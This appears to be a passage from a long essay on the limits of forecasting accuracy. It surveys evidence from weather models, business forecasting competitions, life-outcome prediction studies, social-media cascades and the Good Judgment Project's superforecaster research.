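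Some of Alexander's draft readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well, because a program can practise against itself millions of times. He answered that this affects how hard it is to build a superhuman forecaster, but he was asking only how far humans are from the best possible play. That's a fair answer, but chess and forecasting also differ in the information available. Chess players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so they have all the information needed to find the best move, whereas a forecaster may lack a fact that no amount of thinking can supply. Chess shows that experts can be far from the limit at something people have studied for centuries, but we can't use the size of that gap to calculate how much forecasters could improve.

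### What the limits would mean in practice

Alexander illustrates the scores with an imaginary prediction market whose main traders are somewhere between the Pros and Samotsvety in skill. The market gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen. He calculates that systems at his three limits would, on average, give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

The average gain of four points comes from larger changes in individual forecasts. If the market is well calibrated, half of the events it puts at 50% will happen. Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives 64% to half of those events and 36% to the rest. Its average forecast for the events that happen is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%. The table applies the same calculation to all three.

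| Comparison | Limit | Average forecast when the event happens | A pattern of forecasts that gives this average | Brier score, against the market's 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple formulas | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety over the Pros | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess engines over grandmasters | 85 | 62% | 75% or 25% | 0.19 |

Alexander would be excited by any of these. He usually already knows that a probability isn't 10% or 90%, and he checks a market to learn whether it is nearer 55% or 75%. He would find a system useful if it could distinguish a 64% event from a 36% one when the market couldn't.

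Alexander's percentages depend on how the scores are converted, though. Assuming the traders score 43, applying Metaculus's formula directly gives 57%, 62% and 76%. Shrinking the scale so that its 120 points match the 69 available on a yes-or-no question gives 54%, 57% and 64%, close to his figures. He also says he relied increasingly on AI for his rough calculations. His percentages are best read as illustrations of what an ordinary-sized advance might look like.

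### Why 0.13 against 0.04 doesn't measure the room

Alexander's comparison between geopolitics and sport involves less guesswork. The Pros beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.13 Brier points, while the football markets beat it by 0.04, but this gap could be due entirely to differences between the questions they were forecasting.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) shows how much scores can depend on the questions alone. Lu gave language models news articles and Metaculus questions from 2024, then split the results by subject. With the same method, OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.09 on health and biology and 0.19 on environment and energy, so it beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.16 and 0.06 respectively. The difference between those margins is as large as the one between the Pros and the football markets. The health score is imprecise because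 it comes from only 31 questions, but even a precise score would not show that o3 had more room to improve at health than at the environment.

### Time, talent and understanding

A more direct reason to expect room for improvement is that human forecasters have limited time. In July 2026 Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that a skilled human may need several hours to find a mispriced question and several more to model it. Most prediction markets have too little money in them to draw the best forecasters away from their jobs. Hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, whereas an AI system gave Alexander a forecast with 212 sources in five minutes for $8.

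This is a good argument about neglected questions, where a little research might remove a lot of error. It is weaker for elections or football games, because thousands of people already study them and more reading helps only if it turns up something new.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people's forecasts could be much more accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. The gain might be different for the best forecasters, but they make avoidable mistakes too. In early 2025 the Pros gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a quarterly contest, and one did. According to Metaculus, they gave too much weight to the bots' early rankings of 277th and 299th. The bots had put the chance at 81%, but partly because they failed to find their own rankings.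 Metaculus chose this example as one of the Pros' worst misses, so it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

The AI Futures Project argues that the best forecaster in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world, and that a larger population would produce someone better still. Evolution didn't select people for good Brier scores, so it would be a strange coincidence if the current champion were exactly at the limit. A gap between the human record and the ceiling is therefore likely, but it could be large or small. In the same essay, the AI Futures Project grants that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that the room to improve "may not be very much".

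*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people in two other fields mistook a human limit for a limit set by the problem. Accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI has also proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for years.

The examples show that a long plateau among experts is poor evidence of a ceiling. But a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its shape, and a theorem follows from its axioms, so anyone clever enough could work out the answer from the information available. The outcome of next year's election may not be determined by any information available today.

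The author's more general point, that we can't tell how random the world is while we understand it so poorly, is harder to dismiss. It is a reason not to be confident either that there is a great deal of room above human forecasters or that there is little.

According to the essay, the former chess champion Garry Kasparov also argued, until at least 2017, that a human with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. The author estimates that the human had stopped adding anything around 2013. Machines could likewise come to outperform Narayanan and Kapoor's trained teams with simple tools, if enough of the error in forecasting is removable.

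Alexander thinks some questions resemble protein folding more than football, in that answering them depends more on understanding than on luck. His example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who really understood AI could tell whether progress would continue, and someone who really understood economics could tell whether cheap machine labour would replace workers or make them more valuable. Apart from accidents such as an asteroid strike, he suggests, someone who understood both could know almost everything there is to know about the answer. He probably underrates politics, since governments could ban or subsidise the technology for reasons nobody can foresee in 2026. Still, he is right that such questions exist. Many of them won't resolve for decades, so forecasters get few chances to show that they have the understanding.

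### Where the two sides disagree

Several of the disagreements are about facts that existing records can at least partly check:

- Have statistical models stopped improving? Reeves's football formula got most of the available gain from a few numbers. If models in other fields have also flattened despite better data and more computing power, his view looks stronger.
- Have superforecasters stopped improving? Narayanan and Kapoor think trained teams are already close to the limit. Alexander thinks Samotsvety shows that the best people keep finding more to gain.
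- Has AI passed the best humans on the same questions, and by how much? A narrow lead would suit AGI Friday, where Reeves predicted one. A wide and lasting lead would mean that humans were never near the ceiling.
- Where have AI's gains come from? Averaging away random scatter and correcting calibration can only help so much, whereas better information and better reasoning might keep paying off.
- Can AI improve on the prices in large prediction markets? If those prices already contain nearly everything knowable, it should find little to correct.
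- Does forecasting skill carry over to distant events, to "what if" questions and to the future of AI itself? Alexander's hopes for understanding over chance rest largely on questions like these, where few forecasts have had time to resolve.

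## Whether statistical models have levelled off

The 2010 football study tested statistical models at a single point in time. Whether such models stop improving is easier to judge in fields where researchers have kept adding data, computing power and new methods, and have checked the results. Weather forecasting has the longest such record. Business forecasting contests go back to 1982, and more recently large teams of researchers have tried to predict how individual lives turn out and which posts will spread online.

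### Weather

Most weather forecasts since the 1950s have come from physics simulations. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, estimates the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in each one from satellites, balloons and ground stations, and applies the laws of motion and heat to calculate the conditions a few minutes later. It repeats this step until the forecast extends a week or so ahead. Meteorologists often score the result by its anomaly correlation, which measures how well the predicted departures from normal weather match the actual ones. A perfect match scores 1, and by convention a forecast is useful while its score stays above 0.6.

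The usual rule of thumb is that the useful range of weather forecasts has grown by about a day per decade since around 1980. *What are the Ultimate Limits for Multi-scale Weather Predictability?* puts that range at about 10 days for the middle latitudes. In a talk, Haiden (2026) reported that the physics-based temperature forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) have improved by about 1% a year on average.

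The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a pioneer of chaos theory, argued in the 1960s that this progress has to stop somewhere because of the way small errors grow, which also underlies Reeves's comparison with next month's weather. In his account, small errors grow faster than large ones. A mistake about one thundercloud soon becomes a mistake about the storm around it, and more slowly a mistake about the whole pressure system. If errors of every size doubled every two days, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by two days, for as long as instruments kept improving. Because smaller errors grow faster, each halving adds less time than the one before.

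Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes four days to spread from the size of a country to the size of a continent, and that each earlier step takes half as long as the one after it. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …, which never exceeds eight days, however small the first error was. Better instruments would still help, but each improvement would help less than the last.

The usual estimate of the limit on weather forecasting is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Penn State's *Predictability limit* describes a later study that used two of the best global models and also estimated about two weeks. It found that cutting the starting error to a tenth of its current size would extend forecasts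 by at most five days, to about 15. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the study's methods, and the team defended them in a *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020). Other simulations that Vonich and Hakim review put the limit at 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Two weeks is therefore a rough figure that depends on the region and the definition of skill.

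### What machine learning added

Lorenz was also sceptical that anyone could forecast the weather well just by learning from past weather. The obvious method was to find a past day that looked like today and see what came next, but by one estimate this would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks can now learn to forecast well from about 40 years of records. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, explain that these networks learn to turn the state of the whole atmosphere into its state 6 to 24 hours later, then take their own output as the next input. They beat the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

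ECMWF put its own machine-learning system, AIFS, into full operation on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that later assessments found errors 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, this means up to an extra day of warning. At the old rates of improvement, 1% a year and a day per decade, these gains would have taken about 5 to 15 years. ECMWF has since released a second version, which also forecasts ocean waves.

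Some of the advantage may come from how forecasts are scored. Models trained to minimise squared error tend to produce slightly blurred forecasts, which score better on that measure because a blurred storm in roughly the right place has a smaller error than a sharp storm in the wrong one. AIFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model, but tends to underestimate their strength. Machine-learning models also perform poorly on extremes more severe than any in their training data, and physics-based models can still be the better choice for these.

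Most of the gain seems to be real, though, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer an explanation. The training data leave out small, fast events such as individual clouds. A network can therefore learn the average effect of clouds on large weather systems without predicting each cloud, which avoids the fast-growing errors that predicting them would introduce.

They tested the idea on a toy model of the atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. One network was given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times. Another was given all the variables, at the finest time step. Although the second network had much better data, its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The researchers then ran four published versions of the weather model Pangu-Weather, which step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Forecasts from the 24-hour version were useful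 for 9.3 days, and those from the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days.

The drawback of this trick is that the models lack a real butterfly effect. In a physics-based model, a tiny disturbance grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the neural networks it grows slowly, at a rate that doesn't depend on its size. They can even run the weather backwards with some success, up to 6.5 days into the past, which ought to be practically impossible because real weather loses energy to friction and mixing. The networks have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. That helps them predict next week's weather, but it is doubtful that they can show how predictable the real atmosphere is.

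### A month ahead, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural-network weather model, in a study they first circulated as *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability With a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They started the model from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a given date in 2020 and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting state would have to change to reduce the error, changed the numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. After many rounds they lengthened the comparison from two days to five, then eight, and eventually 14 or 32.

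Across 732 forecasts, the average squared error at 10 days fell by 86%, and it fell by at least 77% in every case. In the 61 cases compared over a longer period, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill until day 33.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because the method uses the future weather to choose the starting state. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and describe the result as proof that such starting states exist, but they have no method for finding them in real time. The study's closest thing to a usable improvement is the average of all 732 corrections, which a forecaster could add to any starting state without knowing the future weather. Adding it reduced the error by 1 to 2%.

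There is some evidence that the corrections fixed real mistakes in the weather records rather than merely steering GraphCast towards the right answer. They were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and they made physical sense. On average, they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other research suggests the records understate. The starting states also contained only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to reproduce, too few to simply store the answer.

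The corrected starting states helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less. They reduced GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62%, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Some of this gap arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of each correction. The rest suggests that many of the corrections compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should lead to a good forecast of real weather a month later. They suspect that small-scale errors affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. The findings of Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest another explanation. A model without a butterfly effect responds smoothly to small changes, so someone who already knows what the weather did can adjust the starting state until the model reproduces it, even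 if the real atmosphere would have developed differently from the same start. Vonich and Hakim's experiment is a reason to be less sure of the two-week limit, but it does not show that forecasters will ever be able to predict the weather a month ahead.

Weather accuracy has therefore not reached a plateau. Forecasts are useful for about 10 days against a probable limit of two weeks or a little more, and if that limit is real, it exists because the weather itself is unpredictable. Machine learning broke through a supposed barrier using records that were available to everyone, so the physics-based models must have contained error that a different method could remove. This complicates Reeves's comparison between forecasting and next month's weather. A month ahead is past the limit, but at five or ten days there was still room to improve on the experts' forecasts, even after decades of steady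 gains. How well the comparison holds depends largely on whether predicting a coup or a ceasefire is more like predicting next week's weather or next month's.

### Sales figures and share prices

Businesses mostly forecast time series, meaning records of one quantity over time, such as the monthly sales of a product. A common simple method is exponential smoothing:

next forecast = α × latest value + (1 − α) × previous forecast

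With α at 0.3, a shop that forecast 100 sales and made 120 would forecast 106 for the next month. The formula uses no information about customers, prices or the economy.

In 1982 the statistician Spyros Makridakis began the contests now called the M competitions to find out which forecasting methods work best. The organisers give entrants the early part of each time series, withhold the rest and score the forecasts against it. The first contest became famous for finding that sophisticated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, as Oracle's *M6 the forecasting equivalent of ImageNet* recounts. The second and third contests, in 1993 and 2000, gave little reason to change that view. For more than 30 years, it was reasonable to conclude from these results that simple formulas already used nearly all the information in a sales record.

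The fourth contest, M4, overturned that conclusion in 2018. It used 100,000 series, and the main benchmark was the average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, won with a hybrid that was nearly 10% more accurate than the benchmark. He used exponential smoothing to track the level and seasonal pattern of each series, and a neural network trained on many series at once to learn how such patterns usually continue. The older methods had been fitted to each series separately. However, all six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than the benchmark.

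Two years later, in M5, machine learning won outright. Entrants forecast Walmart's daily sales using information about prices, promotions and holidays. The winner combined models made of many small decision trees, with each tree correcting the mistakes of the ones before it. Its error was about 22% lower than that of the best simple benchmark. Machine-learning methods had already done well in business contests on the website Kaggle, which academic forecasters had largely overlooked.

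Even so, only about 7.5% of the 5,507 teams in M5 beat the best version of exponential smoothing. The winner's advantage was largest for total sales and shrank to a few per cent for single products in single shops. Whether somebody buys a particular brand of soup on a particular Tuesday is mostly chance, so better methods can't predict it much more accurately.

| Competition | What entrants forecast | Result against simple benchmarks |
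|---|---|---|
| M1 to M3 (1982–2000) | Business and economic series | No consistent advantage for complex methods |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 series of many kinds | Winning hybrid nearly 10% more accurate |
| M5 (2020) | Walmart's daily sales | Winning machine-learning entry about 22% more accurate |
| M6 (2022–23) | Prices of 100 shares and funds | Average team's investments did much worse |

The sixth contest turned to financial markets, where the efficient market hypothesis predicts that nobody should do well. If a price already reflects all public information about a company, only news that nobody has yet can move it. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest designed partly to test this idea on 100 traded assets. Entrants had to forecast how the assets would rank against each other and decide how to invest. *Announcing the M6 forecasting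 competition* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2022) explains that the contest ran live, so entrants could use any information they liked and add their own judgement to their models.

The gains of M4 and M5 disappeared in M6. Investment results were scored by a ratio of return to risk (higher is better). The simple benchmark scored 0.453 and the average team −3.421, according to *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (2025). A few very poor entries may have lowered that average, but the typical entrant had no easy way to beat the benchmark. Forecasts that stayed close to the long-run average tended to do slightly better than bold ones.

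The same study presents a method that would have scored 5.045 on the M6 data, but the method appeared after the contest had finished. It is much easier to design a winning strategy for a market when you can look up what happened. Vonich and Hakim's month-long weather forecasts benefited from hindsight more directly, but both cases show how large a gain can look when the results are already known.

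### Pretrained time-series models

A newer approach uses the same method as chatbots. Companies train one large model on a huge collection of time series so that it can forecast new series without further training. Amazon's Chronos, from 2024, turns each value into a token, as a language model does with pieces of words, and then predicts the next token. Its developers reported that on new data sets it was about as accurate as models trained specifically on those data sets, and occasionally more accurate.

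Nixtla, a forecasting company, soon ran its own test on more than 50,000 series, many of them from the M competitions. An average of four traditional statistical methods was about 10% more accurate than the largest version of Chronos, and several times faster. This resembled the result of the 1982 M competition, in which simple methods often did as well as complex ones. Nixtla sells a competing model, so it had a reason to want Chronos to do poorly, but it published the code for others to check.

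Amazon released Chronos-2 in October 2025 and reported the best results so far on three collections of test series. Its largest advantage was on tasks that supplied related information, such as planned promotions, along with the series. In finance, results remained much as they had been in M6. A November 2025 study by Rahimikia, Ni and Wang tested pretrained models on daily share returns from around the world and found that off-the-shelf versions performed poorly, even after some extra training. Models trained from scratch on financial data did considerably better. Published test series can also end up in a model's training data, which makes good scores on old contests somewhat less trustworthy.

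Simple and complex methods were long evenly matched because formulas that used one series at a time had gone about as far as they could. Accuracy improved again with models that learned from thousands of series, and later from prices and promotions. Financial forecasting has levelled off for a different reason. The information that would improve a forecast either doesn't exist yet or stops being useful as soon as enough traders have it, and nothing in M6 or the tests of pretrained models shows a general way around that.

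### Predicting lives

Predictions about people have a much worse record. Salganik, Lundberg, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest, and reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams the same data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 survey answers for each. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had suffered material hardship and whether a parent had lost a job.

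The best score for grades, 0.19, is an R², the share of the variation between families that a model accounts for. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship and only 0.03 for job loss. For a yes-or-no outcome, R² is the fraction by which a forecaster improves on the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. About 21% of the parents in the training data had lost a job, so always forecasting 21% would score about 0.166, and the best team would have scored about 0.161.

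Salganik and colleagues compared these entries with a model that used four facts: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and the same outcome, or a close proxy, measured at age 9. The best complex models were only somewhat more accurate than this one, and many entries were less accurate. The teams used very different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and averaging them hardly helped. The size of the error depended mostly on the family being predicted and only slightly on the technique.

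The sample of 4,242 families was small for so many questions, so this apparent ceiling may not be a real one. Lundberg and colleagues note that even if every survey answer were yes or no, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model can't learn what usually happens to children with a certain combination of answers if the data don't include at least two such children. Asking fewer questions would make learning easier but discard facts that matter. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said in Princeton SPIA's *Research & Policy Briefs* (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

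### When data are no longer scarce

A Dutch contest avoided the problem of sample size. For *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. (Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan, is a co-author.) Some teams used a detailed survey of a few thousand people and trained their models on the roughly 1,000 whose outcomes were known. Others used government records on income, housing, work and family for the whole population and trained on about four million people.

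The contest scored entries by F1, which combines the share of new parents that a model identified with the share of its predicted parents who had a child. A perfect score is 1.

| Data | Basic demographic model | Single question about wanting children | Best model | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Government records | 0.19 | Not available | 0.59 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

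Complex models easily beat the demographic model, which used facts such as age, education and existing children. In the survey, though, a model that used only people's answers about whether and when they wanted a child beat most of the entries. Beyond about 100,000 people, more data helped little. Two newer kinds of AI each scored 0.57, slightly below the winning set of decision trees: a transformer (the type of neural network used in chatbots) trained on people's life histories, and a language model trained on similar records rewritten as text.

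These results resemble those of Fragile Families, but Sivak and colleagues also estimated the ceiling. They simulated people whose age, partnership and wish for a child were known exactly, then added chance based on medical research on conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. Of two identical couples who start trying at the same time, one may conceive in the first month and the other in the third year, too late to count. The best possible predictions in this simulated population scored between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data set and on how many births result from failed contraception.

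The true ceiling is probably lower, because the simulation assumes that everyone who has a partner and wants a child starts trying immediately and never breaks up or changes their mind. No survey from 2020 could record a separation in 2022. Still, the gap is wide enough that chance in conception and pregnancy can't be the main reason such varied models stopped at 0.59. That plateau came largely from missing information. When Sivak and colleagues added the predictions from government records to the best survey model, its score on a comparable set of cases rose from 0.63 to 0.68, whereas combining the best models that used the same data had brought no improvement.

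Language models may be able to use information that older methods could not. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The study covers only one group, from a school system that has since changed, but essays contain details that questionnaires don't cover. If AI improves predictions of people's lives beyond the current plateau, it will more likely do so by using such texts than by finding a better formula for the same survey data.

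### Why good knowledge may not be enough

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) studied how often people on Twitter share a post, a subject with far more data than any family survey provides. They collected 852 million tweets containing links from February 2015 and tried to predict each tweet's number of retweets using what was known before it was posted. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

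Facts about the content, such as its topic and the website it came from, explained less than 5% of the variation. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised this to nearly 20%. Adding the average number of retweets for the user's past tweets raised it to 42%, or 48% for the tweets with the most complete data. That average alone did almost as well as all the features together. An earlier study had reached about 34%, so better data and methods had helped, but more than half the variation remained unexplained.

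To find out how much of the rest was luck, Martin and colleagues built an artificial Twitter with 7 million users. In each run, one user shared a post, and everyone who saw it had a fixed chance of passing it on. The researchers repeated every combination of user and post 1,000 times, which is impossible in real life, for about 8 billion runs. If the same user shared the same post in the same network and got 3 retweets in one run and 300 in another, the difference could only be chance. They compared the variation within these repeats with the overall variation to calculate the best R² that anyone could achieve.

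When all posts were equally catchy, the ceiling was about 0.93 at realistic settings, and a forecaster could achieve it by knowing only who was posting, since a celebrity reaches more people than a stranger. But when catchiness varied by 15% from post to post, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew exactly how catchy each post was.

Differences between posts make them harder to predict, even though a forecaster who knows about the differences has more information, because catchier posts are also much more erratic. In the simplest textbook model of sharing, where each person who shares a post causes R others to share it on average, the average number of people who share it is 1/(1 − R) and the variance is R/(1 − R)³.

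| Average new shares per person (R) | Average total | Variance of total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 900 |

As R rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the average total grows sevenfold, but the variance grows about a thousandfold. A few early accidents, such as whether someone with a huge following sees a catchy post, determine whether it reaches a handful of people or thousands. Even if you know exactly how catchy the post is, you can predict only the average of the possible outcomes, not which one will happen.

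Imperfect knowledge lowers the ceiling further. In one realistic setting where all posts were equally catchy, a forecaster could reach an R² of 0.8 if their estimate of catchiness was typically off by 20%, but less than 0.6 if it was typically off by 30%. Martin and colleagues concluded that the practical limit for real tweets is probably not far above the 0.48 they had achieved.

That conclusion depends heavily on the simulation, which leaves out a lot, including the tendency of similar people to follow each other and the limits on how much anyone can read. The real-world models also had very little information about what a post meant. They had data on a link's topic, such as politics, but not on whether it was funny or would make people furious. A modern language model can at least attempt to estimate this, so some of the error the study attributes to luck may come from missing information.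 No new method in the study had broken the plateau, though. Of all the records here, it is still the best candidate for one caused by an unpredictable world, because the simulation shows how a plateau could arise even if a forecaster knew everything about the starting conditions.

Protests, bank runs and political scandals may also spread from person to person, so forecasters could face a similar limit when predicting them before they begin. The limit weakens once events are under way. Martin and colleagues excluded "peeking", which means predicting the final size of something after watching how it starts, because they wanted to know whether anyone can predict success in advance. Peeking works much better than predicting in advance. A film's opening weekend is a very good guide to its total earnings, and a post that has already spread widely will probably spread further. People who forecast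 world events can usually peek, since they can revise their probabilities every day until a question closes.

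## Whether superforecasters have stopped improving

Much of what researchers know about forecasting world events comes from a tournament held from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five university groups recruited forecasters and sent IARPA a daily probability for every open question. After two years the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*).

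Typical questions were whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012 and whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. IARPA wanted hard questions, so it tried to leave out events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance. The forecasters were volunteers who received $150 to $250 a year, regardless of their accuracy. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of them made more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions in four years.

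### What made forecasts better

The project randomly assigned most volunteers to working conditions, so researchers could separate the effect of a method from the talent of the people using it. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, when 199 questions stayed open for an average of 102 days.

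Some volunteers took a training course of less than an hour that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 12% in each of the four years. In the first year, it helped people with high cognitive test scores less than it helped others. The researchers thought this might reflect a ceiling on accuracy, but the pattern did not return in later years.

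Other volunteers worked in teams of about 15, sharing news and criticising each other's reasoning on a website. At the end of the first year, the project put the 60 most accurate forecasters, about 2% of the total, in five elite teams. These 60 were the first superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, halved to match the modern scale. This conversion is exact only for yes-or-no questions.

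| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained individuals | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Untrained teams | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Trained teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were slightly more accurate in a question's first week than untrained individuals were in its last week. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams and 1.4 for people working alone.

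The project then combined everyone's forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The algorithm also moved the average closer to 0% or 100%. For example, a group average of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Squaring those odds gives about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. This makes sense if people reached 70% using different evidence, because their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's. The project used past data to estimate how much to adjust the average.

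Mellers and colleagues reported in a 2019 chapter that the algorithm beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%. That margin probably includes the effects of training, teamwork and selection as well as the algorithm itself.

### Whether the lead lasted

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters as a group stayed accurate two years in a row. Individuals were less steady, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

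A retention rate of 70% is surprisingly high. If accuracy followed a bell curve in both years with a correlation of 0.65, only about a quarter of the top 2% would stay there. The very best forecasters may be steadier than everyone else, but the elite teams probably helped too. Some members may have become a little less accurate on their own, and working with other good forecasters may have made up for it. If so, the steady average is weaker evidence of natural talent than it seems.

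Talent mattered, though. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the volunteers over two years and found that the best forecasters were better at spotting patterns, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also spent longer on each question and changed their forecasts more often.

### Whether practice helped

Moore and colleagues found that volunteers with one, two and three years of experience were about equally well calibrated, though calibration improved within each year. They also report that the outcome a forecaster thought most likely happened 57% of the time in the first month of the tournament and 76% of the time in the last month of the third year. The questions had changed by then, so this increase doesn't show that anyone got better.

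Chang and colleagues also found no significant benefit from having taken part before. In the second year, untrained veterans did no better than untrained newcomers, and in the third they did 9% worse. This comparison may understate how much people learned, because the project kept moving its best performers out of the pool of veterans and into elite teams. In all four years, people who updated each forecast more often tended to be more accurate, which suggests that paying more attention to each question helped.

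### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) tried to work out why some of these forecasters were more accurate than others. They divided the causes into three types. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much the forecaster's evidence reveals about the outcome. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

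They explain the idea with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The Brier scores below follow from their example.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.19 |
| Biased: thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 0.20 |
| Noisy: sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
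| Informed: sees the real first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Fully informed: sees both tosses | 0% or 100% | 0 |

The noisy and informed forecasters give the same two answers equally often. Only the informed forecaster's answers correlate with the outcome, so the researchers can tell noise from information once they have forecasts on many questions.

They applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The effects of the three factors interact, since good information does little for someone whose forecasts are very noisy. The researchers therefore changed the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the results. Each share in the table is one factor's contribution divided by the total.

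| Comparison | Reduction in expected Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained to trained individuals | 7% | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Trained individuals to trained teams | 18% | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Trained teams to superforecasters | 33% | 30% | 19% | 51% |
| Untrained individuals to superforecasters | 47% | 32% | 17% | 50% |

Noise was the largest factor every time. Satopää and colleagues concluded that superforecasters owed their accuracy more to discipline than to noticing subtle clues in the news that others missed, the skill earlier accounts had credited them with. This result partly reflects how the model defines noise, which includes overconfidence. Someone who consistently says 95% when the evidence supports 80% is noisy in this sense.

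### Why gains from noise run out

A forecaster who has eliminated both noise and bias can improve only by learning more. The model's formula gives a rough idea of how close the superforecasters were to that point.

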